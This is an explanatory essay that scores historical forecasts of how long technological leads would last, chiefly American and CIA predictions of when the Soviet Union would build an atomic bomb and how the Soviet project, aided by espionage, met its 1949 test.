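# How long past technological monopolies lasted, compared with predictions

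## How to score a forecast about a technological lead

A technological monopoly is a period in which only one country, alliance or company can make or use a technology. The holder wants to know how long it will last because that affects how fast to build, what to keep secret and whether to bargain while still ahead. Since 1945, officials, scientists and journalists have forecast how long monopolies would last on the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, jet engines, strong cryptography (ciphers that outsiders cannot break in practice) and stealth aircraft, and they now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence. Enough time has passed to check most of the older forecasts against events.

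The best-known forecast about a technological lead was badly wrong. On 29 November 1945, Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, told the US Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that another nation working in complete secrecy could probably produce a bomb in 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20. The Soviet Union exploded one on 29 August 1949, three years and nine months later.

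On a fair first reading, Groves overestimated the lead by a factor of four or five. But that figure assumes what he meant by producing a bomb and ignores the conditions he attached. Most forecasts about leads need similar clarification before they can be compared.

### Choosing the milestone

A lead is the time between the leader reaching a stated milestone and a rival reaching the same one, so its start and end dates depend on the milestone chosen. If the milestone is the first test explosion, the American atomic lead lasted a little over four years, from 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project set off its first device in New Mexico, to the Soviet test of August 1949. If the milestone is a stockpile large enough to fight a war with, the lead started and ended later. The sensible milestone may be a working copy for a jet engine, or a squadron in service for a stealth aircraft. For a cipher,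 it may be the software becoming available to anyone who wants it.

Groves switched milestones within a few sentences. He first spoke of a nation that could "catch up and produce a bomb", then of that nation "catching up with us to where we stand today". By then the United States had whole industrial plants producing bomb material, so matching it would take far more work than exploding one bomb. Groves also allowed rivals about two years to master the fundamental science. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, objected that the government had already published the fundamental science in an official report that anyone could buy. McMahon was referring to the physical principles, which Groves agreed had been known since 1939, whereas Groves used the term to mean everything a country must know before it can start designing plants.

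In the late 1940s, "having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, producing the fuel, testing a device, holding a sizable stockpile, or being able to hit American cities. Few forecasters said which they meant, which the historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, calls the problem of specification. A person could honestly predict "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, because the prediction might refer to a different milestone each time. The vagueness also made forecasters seem to agree. Many well-informed people said five years, which made the number look reliable, but their reasons differed and sometimes contradicted one another.

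Some estimates were more careful and dated each stage separately. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) quotes an American intelligence estimate of 31 October 1946 that expected a Soviet bomb to reach the production stage between 1950 and 1953, and a stockpile by 1956. A reader can check each of these two forecasts against its own event.

Forecasts of when a rival will first build a weapon need a separate score from forecasts of how many it will then have, because the errors can run in opposite directions. American analysts expected the first Soviet nuclear test years later than it came. In 1950, after that test, NSC-68, a policy paper for the National Security Council, predicted that the Soviet Union would have as many as 200 nuclear weapons by mid-1954. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of six decades of nuclear forecasts, calls that figure a gross overestimate.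 A single score for "Soviet nuclear capability" would hide the fact that the first prediction was too low and the second too high.

### The duration ratio

Once the milestone is fixed, a forecast can be scored by its duration ratio, which is the actual time from the forecast to the milestone divided by the predicted time. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right. A ratio below 1 means the lead ended sooner than predicted, and a ratio above 1 means it lasted longer. Both times are measured from the day of the forecast, not the day the lead began, because the forecaster already knew how long the lead had lasted by then.

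The CIA's estimates make a convenient example because they name dates. By 1 July 1948, as Steury recounts, the agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Mid-1953 was 5 years off. The Soviet test came 424 days later, or 1.16 years:

duration ratio = 1.16 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.23

After the forecast, the monopoly lasted less than a quarter as long as the analysts thought most likely. Even against their earliest date, two years away, the ratio of actual to predicted time is only 0.58. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman from the same month, repeats both dates and describes the earlier one as only "remotely possible". Its dates are for completing a bomb, and the Soviets must have completed theirs somewhat before they tested it, so the true ratio is, if anything, slightly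 lower.

A forecast given as a range gets a ratio for each end, so Groves's 15 to 20 years gets 0.25 and 0.19. A forecast that doesn't give a number of years, such as "never", gets no ratio. Gordin quotes another example from a 1948 letter by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer expected the Soviets to go without one "for a long time to come". He later admitted that this was a bad guess, but the error can't be measured in years.

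The ratio heavily penalizes forecasters who repeat an old date as that date approaches. The CIA last circulated its mid-1953 projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. The calendar error was the same as in July 1948, a little under four years, yet the ratio drops from 0.23 to about 0.004. The analysts perhaps deserve some of that penalty, since they had another year to revise their projection. Still, a ratio from the last days of a lead is not comparable with one from its beginning, so it is safer to give the error in years as well.

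A lead that has not ended yet gives only a minimum for the ratio of actual to forecast length. If someone forecast ten years and the rival still has not arrived after fifteen, the ratio is at least 1.5. Leaving such cases out would bias the record towards short leads, because long leads are more likely to be still running.

The ordinary average of ratios can also be misleading. If one lead lasts a quarter of the time forecast (0.25) and another lasts four times as long as forecast (4), the errors are equal and opposite, but the ratios average about 2.1, which wrongly suggests a tendency to underestimate leads. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root gives 1, which correctly shows no overall tendency in either direction.

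Forecasts with conditions attached are harder still to score. Groves's 15 to 20 years assumed complete secrecy. He said a country might do it in 5 to 7 years with a great deal of open help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland. The Soviet project fits neither description, because it was secret but had help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. A defender of Groves could therefore say that his forecast was never tested. But he also gave the senators an unconditional minimum, telling them that the world had at least 5 to 7 years to settle its problems. The ratio for that minimum is between 0.54 and 0.75, which is still a miss, but a much smaller one than for the 15-to-20-year forecast.

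### Rivals, countermeasures and followers

All these examples concern the date on which a rival matches the leader. A lead can also lose its value while the rival is still behind, if somebody finds a countermeasure, such as a radar that can track a stealth aircraft. Senators asked Groves about countermeasures the day before he gave his estimate. He saw no hope of a defence against the atomic bomb, then or in the future, except stopping whatever carried it, and stopping half the carriers would not be enough. He named no date, so his forecast about countermeasures can't be scored as a ratio.

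Later forecasts about defences included numbers. Yusuf reports that American estimates of the Soviet anti-missile system in the late 1960s ran as high as 7,000 launchers. The Soviets ended up with about 100, all of them around Moscow. Part of the gap is due to the 1972 treaty and its 1974 protocol, which limited such systems, and part is due to exaggeration.

People also forecast how many countries will follow, and the natural way to score these forecasts is to count the countries that did. President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. China tested a bomb in 1964 and India in 1974. Even counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, there were seven nuclear powers in 1975.

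But Kennedy had added the condition "unless we are successful", referring to the talks on a nuclear test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban in August 1963, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. He may have been right about what would have happened without those agreements. Officials often warn of an outcome in the hope of preventing it, and a simple count of hits and misses records a successful warning as a miss.

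Yusuf finds that forecasters over the six decades generally expected more nuclear states than appeared, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. The Soviet Union tested much earlier than predicted, and India much later. A single score for nuclear forecasting would let the underestimate of the first rival offset the overestimate of later ones, making the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

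### Five famous cases

A single outcome is weak evidence of how well a forecaster judges uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, gives the example of a general who loses a battle after giving himself a 70 percent chance of winning. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. Researchers therefore usually score many judgments together. The study collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials of NATO countries and their partners, and found that statements to which the officials gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time. These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts. They are a reason to expect overconfidence in official forecasts, but they do not measure how far off a considered estimate of a rival's bomb programme would be.

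Nobody can repeat that exercise for technological leads, because there have been too few of them and the forecasters of the 1940s seldom attached probabilities to their predictions. The duration ratio avoids this problem, but it measures only how far off a forecast was. It doesn't show whether the forecaster had good grounds for confidence.

The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, jet engines, cryptography and stealth aircraft are also not a random sample. People remember these cases, some of them because the lead ended unexpectedly. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, complained in Good Authority that scholars and politicians judge intelligence agencies by large, unrepresentative failures such as Pearl Harbor. His archival research found that American and British assessments of foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War were right well over 90 percent of the time.

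That figure is compatible with the CIA's ratio of 0.23 because the two measure different things. Bollfrass scored how well agencies tracked nuclear programmes in many countries, and he grants that the same agencies failed to warn of particular tests. Predicting when a lead will end is closer to warning of a particular test. He also found that since the 1960s the agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they overestimated it, and the CIA had erred in the same direction in 1949.

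Larger samples of leads exist outside the military. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long it took competitors to begin entering the American market for 46 major new products. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. These products were not state secrets, so the figures do not carry over to military technology. But they show that the normal length of a lead can shrink about tenfold within a century, which is a reason to be cautious about basing a forecast for the 2020s on a case from the 1940s.

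The forecasts that get repeated are also a biased sample. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) reports that Groves told Congress the Soviets would need twenty years, but doesn't mention secrecy or the shorter figure. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* likewise gives his prediction as 20 years, next to Truman's "never". Physicists who said five or six years in 1945 and 1946 were closer to the truth, but their forecasts are less entertaining to quote. A record that keeps "twenty years" and drops "five" makes past forecasters look worse than they were and lowers the ratios. The only way to correct this is to go back to the original wording and score the dull forecasts along with the absurd ones. In the Senate hearing, for example, McMahon asked Groves whether his figures were a guess, and Groves said that they were.

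## Forecasts of the American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

Forecasts of a Soviet atomic bomb began before the Manhattan Project had finished the American one. At the end of September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the men who ran American wartime science, sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a memorandum on what to do about the bomb after the war. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* reports that they thought the Soviets could develop one in three or four years. *Biological Warfare Vannevar Bush's Entering Wedge* (2012) recounts that they also warned Stimson that secrecy would not work in the long term. They wanted countries to exchange scientific information freely, under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and plant. The Soviets tested their first bomb four years and eleven months after the memorandum, somewhat later than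 Bush and Conant had predicted. Few later forecasts were too short.

For a meeting with President Truman on 25 April 1945, Stimson wrote in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States was practically certain not to hold it indefinitely. In September, his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) gave the Soviets "a minimum of say four years or a maximum of twenty years" to acquire the bomb. He thought the exact figure mattered less than whether they would be cooperative partners by then. The Soviet test came thirteen days before his four-year minimum would have ended, on 11 September 1949.

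The table below lists these forecasts and the main later ones. It includes estimates by the physicists Leo Szilard, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe; Arthur Compton, who had directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory; Arthur Vandenberg, the senior Republican senator on foreign policy; and William Laurence, the journalist who accompanied the Nagasaki mission. Gordin and Steury quote most of them. Few forecasters distinguished between completing a bomb and testing one, so every duration ratio (actual time divided by forecast time) measures actual time up to the Soviet test of 29 August 1949.

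| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Developing a bomb | 3–4 years | 1.64–1.23 |
| 11 September 1945 | Stimson | Control of the secrets of production | 4–20 years | 0.99–0.20 |
| 28 September 1945 | Groves | Solving the scientific, then the industrial problems | 8 years with a major effort, 10–13 at a peacetime pace | 0.49; 0.39–0.30 |
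| 9 October 1945 | Groves | Repeating the American work | 5–20 years | 0.78–0.19 |
| 18 October 1945 | Szilard | A bomb | 6 years | 0.64 |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves | Producing a bomb in complete secrecy | 15–20 years | 0.25–0.19 |
| 10 December 1945 | Vandenberg | Working out "this atom science" | 2 years | 1.86 |
| 10 December 1945 | Denver conference | Developing a bomb | 3–5 years | 1.24–0.74 |
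| 1946 | Seitz and Bethe | Making atomic weapons | 5 years | 0.73–0.53, depending on the month |
| 18 April 1946 | Vandenberg | End of the "secret" | At most 5 years | 0.67 |
| 31 October 1946 | CIA | A bomb at the production stage | 1950–1953 | 0.89–0.39 |
| 1 June 1947 | CIA | A single bomb, worst case | January 1950 | 0.87 |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Producing a bomb | Not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | 0.56; 0.34 |
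| 14 April 1948 | Oppenheimer | A bomb | "A long time" | None |
| 1 May 1948 | Compton | Obtaining a bomb | At least 4 years | 0.33 |
| June 1948 | Groves | Building a bomb, even with American blueprints | At least 10 years from August 1945 | About 0.17 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Completing a first bomb | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable | 0.58; 0.23 |
| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | A bomb | January 1951 | 0.45 |
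| 6 November 1948 | Laurence | A bomb | About 4 years | 0.20 |
| 1 July 1949 | CIA and other agencies | A first bomb | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable | 0.16; 0.04 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | A first bomb | Mid-1953 most probable | 0.004 |

Only the Denver range in the table contains the actual date. A newspaper dispatch from Denver, dated the same day as Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, reports on a conference of scientists and educators who wanted a stronger United Nations. They concluded that other nations could develop the bomb in three to five years, whatever secrecy the United States kept. Compton took part, as did scientists from Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, two of the Manhattan Project's main sites. By 1948 Compton was much less worried. He told a reporter that the Soviets would need at least four more years, and that he wouldn't be surprised if they had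 no bomb before 1970.

Groves gave three estimates in autumn 1945, and much of the difference between them comes from the conditions he attached. In September he allowed three years for the science, assuming efficient administration and access to German scientists, and then five years for the industrial problems with a major effort, or seven to ten without one. (Gordin sums this up as a ten-year estimate.) In October he told a House committee that the time depended entirely on how "all-out" the effort was and on how far the rival "threw security to the winds". In November he gave the Senate his figure for a project kept completely secret. Groves apparently believed that a country had to choose between speed and secrecy, and he gave no estimate for an all-out effort kept secret.

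### The CIA's estimates become more precise and less accurate

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which combined material from the intelligence services into judgments for the whole government, produced the official forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Many of its nuclear analysts had worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. Their first forecast, in October 1946, took up one paragraph of a paper on several Soviet weapons programmes, and they warned that such estimates were educated guesswork at best. They predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and the first Soviet test took place four months before that range began.

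In June 1947 the analysts worked out a worst case for when the Soviets could test a bomb. They believed that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, which put them where the Americans had been in December 1942. The United States had needed about 31 months to get from there to its first test, so at the same pace the Soviets would test a bomb in January 1950. The analysts called this the "absolute lower limit", but the first Soviet test came four months before even that date.

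Six months later the office was almost certain that there would be no Soviet bomb before 1951 and doubted that there would be one before 1953, but it declined to name a probable date. In July 1948 it gave mid-1953 as the probable date and brought the earliest possible date forward again, to mid-1950. Yet the CIA told Truman in the same memorandum that nothing it had learned since December required a change in its argument. In July the two dates were for completing a bomb, but by September, in a memorandum that Gordin quotes, the same dates were for exploding one.

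Between 1946 and July 1948, the analysts narrowed their forecast range towards later dates, which made the forecast more precise but less accurate. The middle of the 1946 range was the start of 1952, about 2.3 years after the actual test. By July 1948, their best guess was 3.8 years after it.

New information did little to correct the CIA's forecast. By mid-1948, geological consultants and field reports had persuaded the agency that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. If a shortage of uranium was holding the Soviets back, larger reserves should have meant an earlier bomb. The analysts did not change the most probable date of the first bomb, but they raised their estimate of how many the Soviets would have by 1955, to a maximum of 20 if the first came in 1953 or 50 if it came in 1950. They had also heard that slow progress had alarmed the "highest Soviet authority" the summer before,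 which could have meant that the project was failing or that Stalin was about to give it whatever it needed.

The office kept to its forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb even after the test. On 9 September 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show that on 20 September the office produced a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In a letter dated the same day to the Air Force's chief of staff about the detection evidence, Bush and other scientists supported the conclusion that the Soviets had exploded a bomb.

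Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the error was only "a few months". That is fair if the error is measured from the CIA's earliest date, mid-1950, which the Soviets beat by ten months. Senator McMahon, who chaired the committee, then read out the CIA's most probable date, which was three years later than the earliest, and a Republican colleague called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Both dates should be reported, because an agency that gives two can defend itself with whichever turns out closer. The most probable date deserves more weight because it was what the analysts expected.

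After the Soviet test, the CIA raised its estimates of the future Soviet stockpile. Its *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, from April 1950, projected that the stockpile would reach 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. Less than two years earlier, the agency had put the maximum at 50 by 1955. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, so the analysts may have overcorrected.

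### Uranium, the American timetable and Soviet industry

Groves was confident partly because the Combined Development Trust, a secret Anglo-American body that bought uranium, controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. He couldn't tell the public this. According to Steury, the high-grade ore available to the Americans was also at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent.

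The CIA took its figures for known Soviet uranium reserves from prewar geological surveys. At that time industry wanted uranium mainly for a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had prospected for it, and most people thought it rare. The surveys were therefore poor evidence of how much a government would find once it badly wanted the metal, though they were decent evidence of what geologists had found by 1939. The CIA had no direct evidence of the deposits that the Soviets were already mining in the Urals by 1946. It did know that they were looking for uranium, because a returning German physicist had reported that a former director of the Joachimsthal uranium mines in Czechoslovakia was prospecting near Tashkent.

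Analysts knew that the Soviets had recruited German specialists, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, but judged that a shortage of good uranium ore negated any advantage from this or from espionage. The British Joint Intelligence Committee also reasoned mainly from uranium, yet its forecast date for a Soviet bomb was two and a half years earlier than the CIA's most probable date, so the uranium argument alone does not explain the CIA's choice of 1953. The CIA also assumed that Western export controls were depriving Soviet plants of equipment, and Steury thinks this probably explains why the CIA moved its date later.

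The long estimates were also based on the American timetable. The CIA admitted to Truman that it had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project its information into the future. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton (2013) finds that many estimates rested solely on the American and German experiences, with no information from the Soviet Union.

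The American record was a poor guide to how long the Soviets would need, and it could make a forecast too long or too short. The Americans had started with richer ore and undamaged industry, but without knowing that a bomb would work. The Soviets had proof that it would, an official American report on the science, and help from spies. As late as July 1950, CIA analysts still did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project. The Americans could also have worked faster. Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that the Army's practice of keeping scientists ignorant of each other's work had delayed the bomb by at least 18 months. He had quarrelled with Groves and was hardly neutral, but even a fraction of that delay would matter in a forecast based on a 31-month interval.

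The third reason for expecting a long monopoly was a low opinion of Soviet industry. Groves consulted the manufacturers who had built his plants. War on the Rocks describes a conversation in May 1945 with G. W. Read of DuPont, which built the Hanford plutonium works. Read recalled that DuPont had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, where the mechanics were so poor that they let the machinery pound itself apart. He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford, even with exact blueprints.

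On 1 June 1945 four executives gave their views to the Interim Committee, a group of officials planning post-war atomic policy. All four were dismissive of Soviet industry, but the three who gave figures gave lower ones than Groves. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought the Soviets, with German help, would need at least three years to get an electromagnetic separation plant fully working. Walter Carpenter of DuPont said they would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, if they already had the basic plans. James Rafferty of Union Carbide said a gaseous diffusion plant would take at least ten years, half of that time to develop the porous barriers that separate the two kinds of uranium. James White of Tennessee Eastman gave no figure, but doubted that the Soviets could make sufficiently precise equipment.

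A country needs only one of these plants to make its first bomb. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a reactor near Chelyabinsk, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, so Carpenter's estimate is the relevant one. The Soviet test came 4.2 years after he spoke, and the reactor must have been running before then, which makes his estimate only slightly too long. Groves, who attended the same meeting, continued to predict twenty years.

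The argument he published three years later had the same weakness. He told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that even complete blueprints, sent to Moscow on the day Japan surrendered, would not have given the Soviets a bomb within a decade. The gaseous diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 construction drawings, and the plans for all of Oak Ridge would weigh more than 230 tons. These figures are a much better guide to the work of copying everything the Americans built than to the work of building one bomb.

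Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet scientists, which was harder to justify. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* notes that the European continent's first cyclotron, a machine for research on atomic nuclei, was operating in Leningrad before 1940.

By July 1949 the analysts had some solid evidence about the Soviet programme, but it misled them. R. Gordon Arneson of the Department of State explained in a covering note that the new estimate was the first to rest on reliable intelligence instead of educated guesses. That intelligence was definite proof of a large Soviet effort to make heavy water, which can be used in one type of reactor. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The other type uses very pure graphite, and the agencies had not heard even low-grade rumours that the Soviets were making or buying any. Arneson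 added that a graphite reactor "cannot however be dismissed", and the Chelyabinsk reactor did use graphite.

His note also describes the estimates as deliberately cautious. Military planners used them, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. Even with that assumption, the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

### The Bitterfeld calcium

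More than two years before the test, the CIA had good evidence that its uranium figures were wrong. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a former I. G. Farben plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled metallic calcium a day. The calcium went by truck to Berlin and then on to Zaporozhe in Ukraine. By mid-January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States then produced 3 to 5 tons a year, so the plant's output was roughly 70 to 120 times the American rate.

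Calcium purified by distillation can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore. Ordinary calcium leaves impurities that make the metal less suitable for a reactor. The Americans used magnesium for this step. Nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of such pure calcium. Analysts calculated from the quantities that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

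That was far more than the known Soviet reserves seemed to allow. In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium-producing reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But the Soviets were thought to have only 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, and the analysts judged that these could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the programme was going badly and that the Soviets had too little metal for more than a very small pilot reactor. The same report gave January 1950 as the absolute lower limit.

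The reasoning is weak even if its figures are accepted. The estimated stocks and reserves would have lasted more than three and a half years at 60 tons a month, if the Soviets could mine the ore fast enough. A shortage of that kind limits how many bombs a country can eventually make but need not delay the first one.

The evidence then got stronger. A source at Bitterfeld supplied shipping manifests for three rail cars of calcium, which left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow. The CIA already knew that Nikolaus Riehl, a German specialist in uranium metal, was working there, and it had a 1945 report of three ten-ton carloads of Czech ore going to the same place. Later in 1947 the agency analysed samples of the calcium and found them suitable for making uranium. Wartime aerial photographs of the Bitterfeld works confirmed the source's production figures. Yet in December the Office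 of Reports and Estimates moved its forecast dates for the Soviet bomb later. By July 1949 the agencies put Soviet stocks of uranium oxide at 1,325 to 2,150 tons, at least two and a half times the 1947 figure, and still expected the bomb in mid-1953.

Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who worked on the case, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them trained as scientists, were more comfortable with geological data than with reports from agents. Steury's account depends heavily on two articles that Lowenhaupt wrote decades later, and the documents behind them are not available, so it may simplify some details. But the quoted passage from June 1947 is hard to dismiss. The office's analysts considered the calcium evidence and drew the right inference, then rejected it in favor of the geological figure, although Burr writes that the office failed to consider the evidence.

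Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, came to much the same conclusion a month after the test. He complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", meaning that estimates of Soviet uranium relied entirely on geological reasoning.

### Whether secret information made forecasts worse

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer atomic monopoly, and that the shorter, less informed guesses were more accurate. Groves, who knew more than anyone about the American project, made the least accurate forecast. The CIA's forecast also fits the pattern. Secrecy plausibly made both forecasts worse, since outsiders who did not know about the uranium monopoly could hardly point out what was wrong with relying on it.

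The other cases fit less well. Bush and Conant had access to nearly everything in 1944, and their forecast was too short. The scientists at the Denver conference included several who had been central to the project, and their range was right. Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. Compton's estimate lengthened between 1945 and 1948, probably not because his access had changed. Laurence, a journalist, gave the same "four years" in 1948 as Compton did. Vandenberg's first guess, two years, was 1.7 years too early, and his revised guess, five years, was hardly more accurate, at 1.6 years too late. The revised statement was at least literally true, because he had said that the secret would probably last no more than five years.

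There were few forecasters, and most of them talked to each other, so the correlation is weak evidence. Each forecaster's view of the hardest part of building a bomb seems to explain the predictions better. Physicists thought it was the physics, which Soviet physicists could obviously do, while Groves, who had also built the Pentagon, thought it was the industry. Interests mattered as well. Gordin reports that the Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, favoured short estimates of the Soviet timetable, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured long ones.

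Long forecasts also weakened the intelligence work that could have corrected them. Houghton points out that American intelligence had correctly concluded in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. After the war, the government let the organization behind that assessment fall apart and was slow to rebuild it, because officials assumed a Soviet bomb was years or even decades away. The weaker organization then produced more estimates that put the Soviet bomb far off.

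Gordin gives the physicists little credit for predicting the date more accurately than Groves. In his view, the obstacles Groves named, such as scarce uranium, ruined industry and the needs of civilians, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most, and the physicists came closer partly because they underestimated those obstacles. This is somewhat unfair to Seitz and Bethe, whose 1946 article considered each country's incentives, technology and access to uranium as well as its scientists. But neither they nor Groves allowed for how much Stalin would take from the rest of the Soviet economy to get a bomb quickly.

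## How the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb by August 1949

Soviet physicists were studying nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project began. In 1939 and 1940 Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton published papers on the conditions for such a reaction, and in 1941 they calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of material, not tons. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped their work before they could publish the calculation. David Holloway, who wrote one of the first full histories of the Soviet project, describes their work in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*.

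On 28 September 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad, Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov was running it by early 1943, though he doubted that it could contribute to the war. Kurchatov (1946), in *Letter from Igor V. Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria*, told the secret police chief that the state of the uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory". (The published date is probably wrong, because the letter reviews progress in 1943–44.) Beria took over the project at the end of 1944. Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, and in May Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more.

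Stalin turned the bomb project into an all-out programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when he signed a decree setting up a special committee on the bomb and a directorate to build and run the plants. The table divides the whole effort into stages, and its reactor dates come from *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000).

| Stage | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
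| Wartime research | 28 September 1942 | 20 August 1945 | 35 |
| All-out programme to first experimental reactor | 20 August 1945 | 25 December 1946 | 16 |
| Experimental reactor to plutonium-producing reactor | 25 December 1946 | 10 June 1948 | 17½ |
| Plutonium-producing reactor to test | 10 June 1948 | 29 August 1949 | 14½ |

Wartime research was the longest phase, but few people worked on it. The all-out programme that followed took 48 months, 32 of which were spent going from a small experimental reactor to a bomb's worth of plutonium and a test. Holloway recalls that problems closed the production reactor for a year. The problems were clearly serious, but a full year's closure is hard to fit into the timeline. It would leave less than three months to make and process the plutonium, and according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's history, the reactor was working satisfactorily by autumn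 1948.

In June 1947, the CIA's worst-case forecast assumed that the Soviets would take 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, as the Americans had. That interval was almost exactly right, but the forecast counted from the wrong date. The Soviet experimental reactor had been running since Christmas Day 1946, and 31 months from then is late July 1949.

Kurchatov first promised the bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss that date. Groves had greatly overestimated how long the Soviets would need, but Kurchatov greatly underestimated it, even though he ran the programme and had information stolen from the Americans.

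### What the spies supplied

The first important document the Soviets stole was a British report from July 1941, in which the MAUD Committee, a group of six physicists advising the government, concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, passed the report to the Soviet embassy in London. Holloway writes that it reached Moscow in October, while an article in Physics Today dates its collection to the summer. Beria suspected a trap and did nothing. When Kurchatov saw the report in autumn 1942, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. According to Oleynikov, he also went through more than 200 intelligence reports on the American project before setting up his laboratory in April 1943.

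Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, supplied the most valuable information. From 1944 he reported on the design of the plutonium bomb and on the properties of plutonium, which Soviet physicists could not measure because they had no samples. In September 1945 he told his courier, Harry Gold, how fast the United States was producing bomb material. A detailed plan of the bomb reached Beria the next month, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

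*Oscar Seborer*, an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, also names Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, as wartime spies there. Both passed on information about the plutonium bomb in 1944 and 1945, though neither knew as much about it as Fuchs. They were probably most useful for checking Fuchs's information, because Beria feared that the Americans were planting false information. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Haynes identified Seborer as a fourth spy. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) quotes an associate's claim that Seborer handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The government files that might show what he knew were still secret.

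Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, explains that he suggested promising ideas in seminars and let the physicists investigate them independently, which gained him a reputation for remarkable intuition. Soviet scientists still did many of the experiments, but wasted less time on the wrong ones. Kurchatov wrote that espionage let them "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

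Khariton, who became head of the weapons laboratory in 1946, told The Independent that his colleagues had been working on their own design. They gave it lower priority because relations with the United States were getting worse and they had the plan of a bomb "we already knew would work". Copying that bomb was quicker, and safer for people who had to answer to Beria if the test failed.

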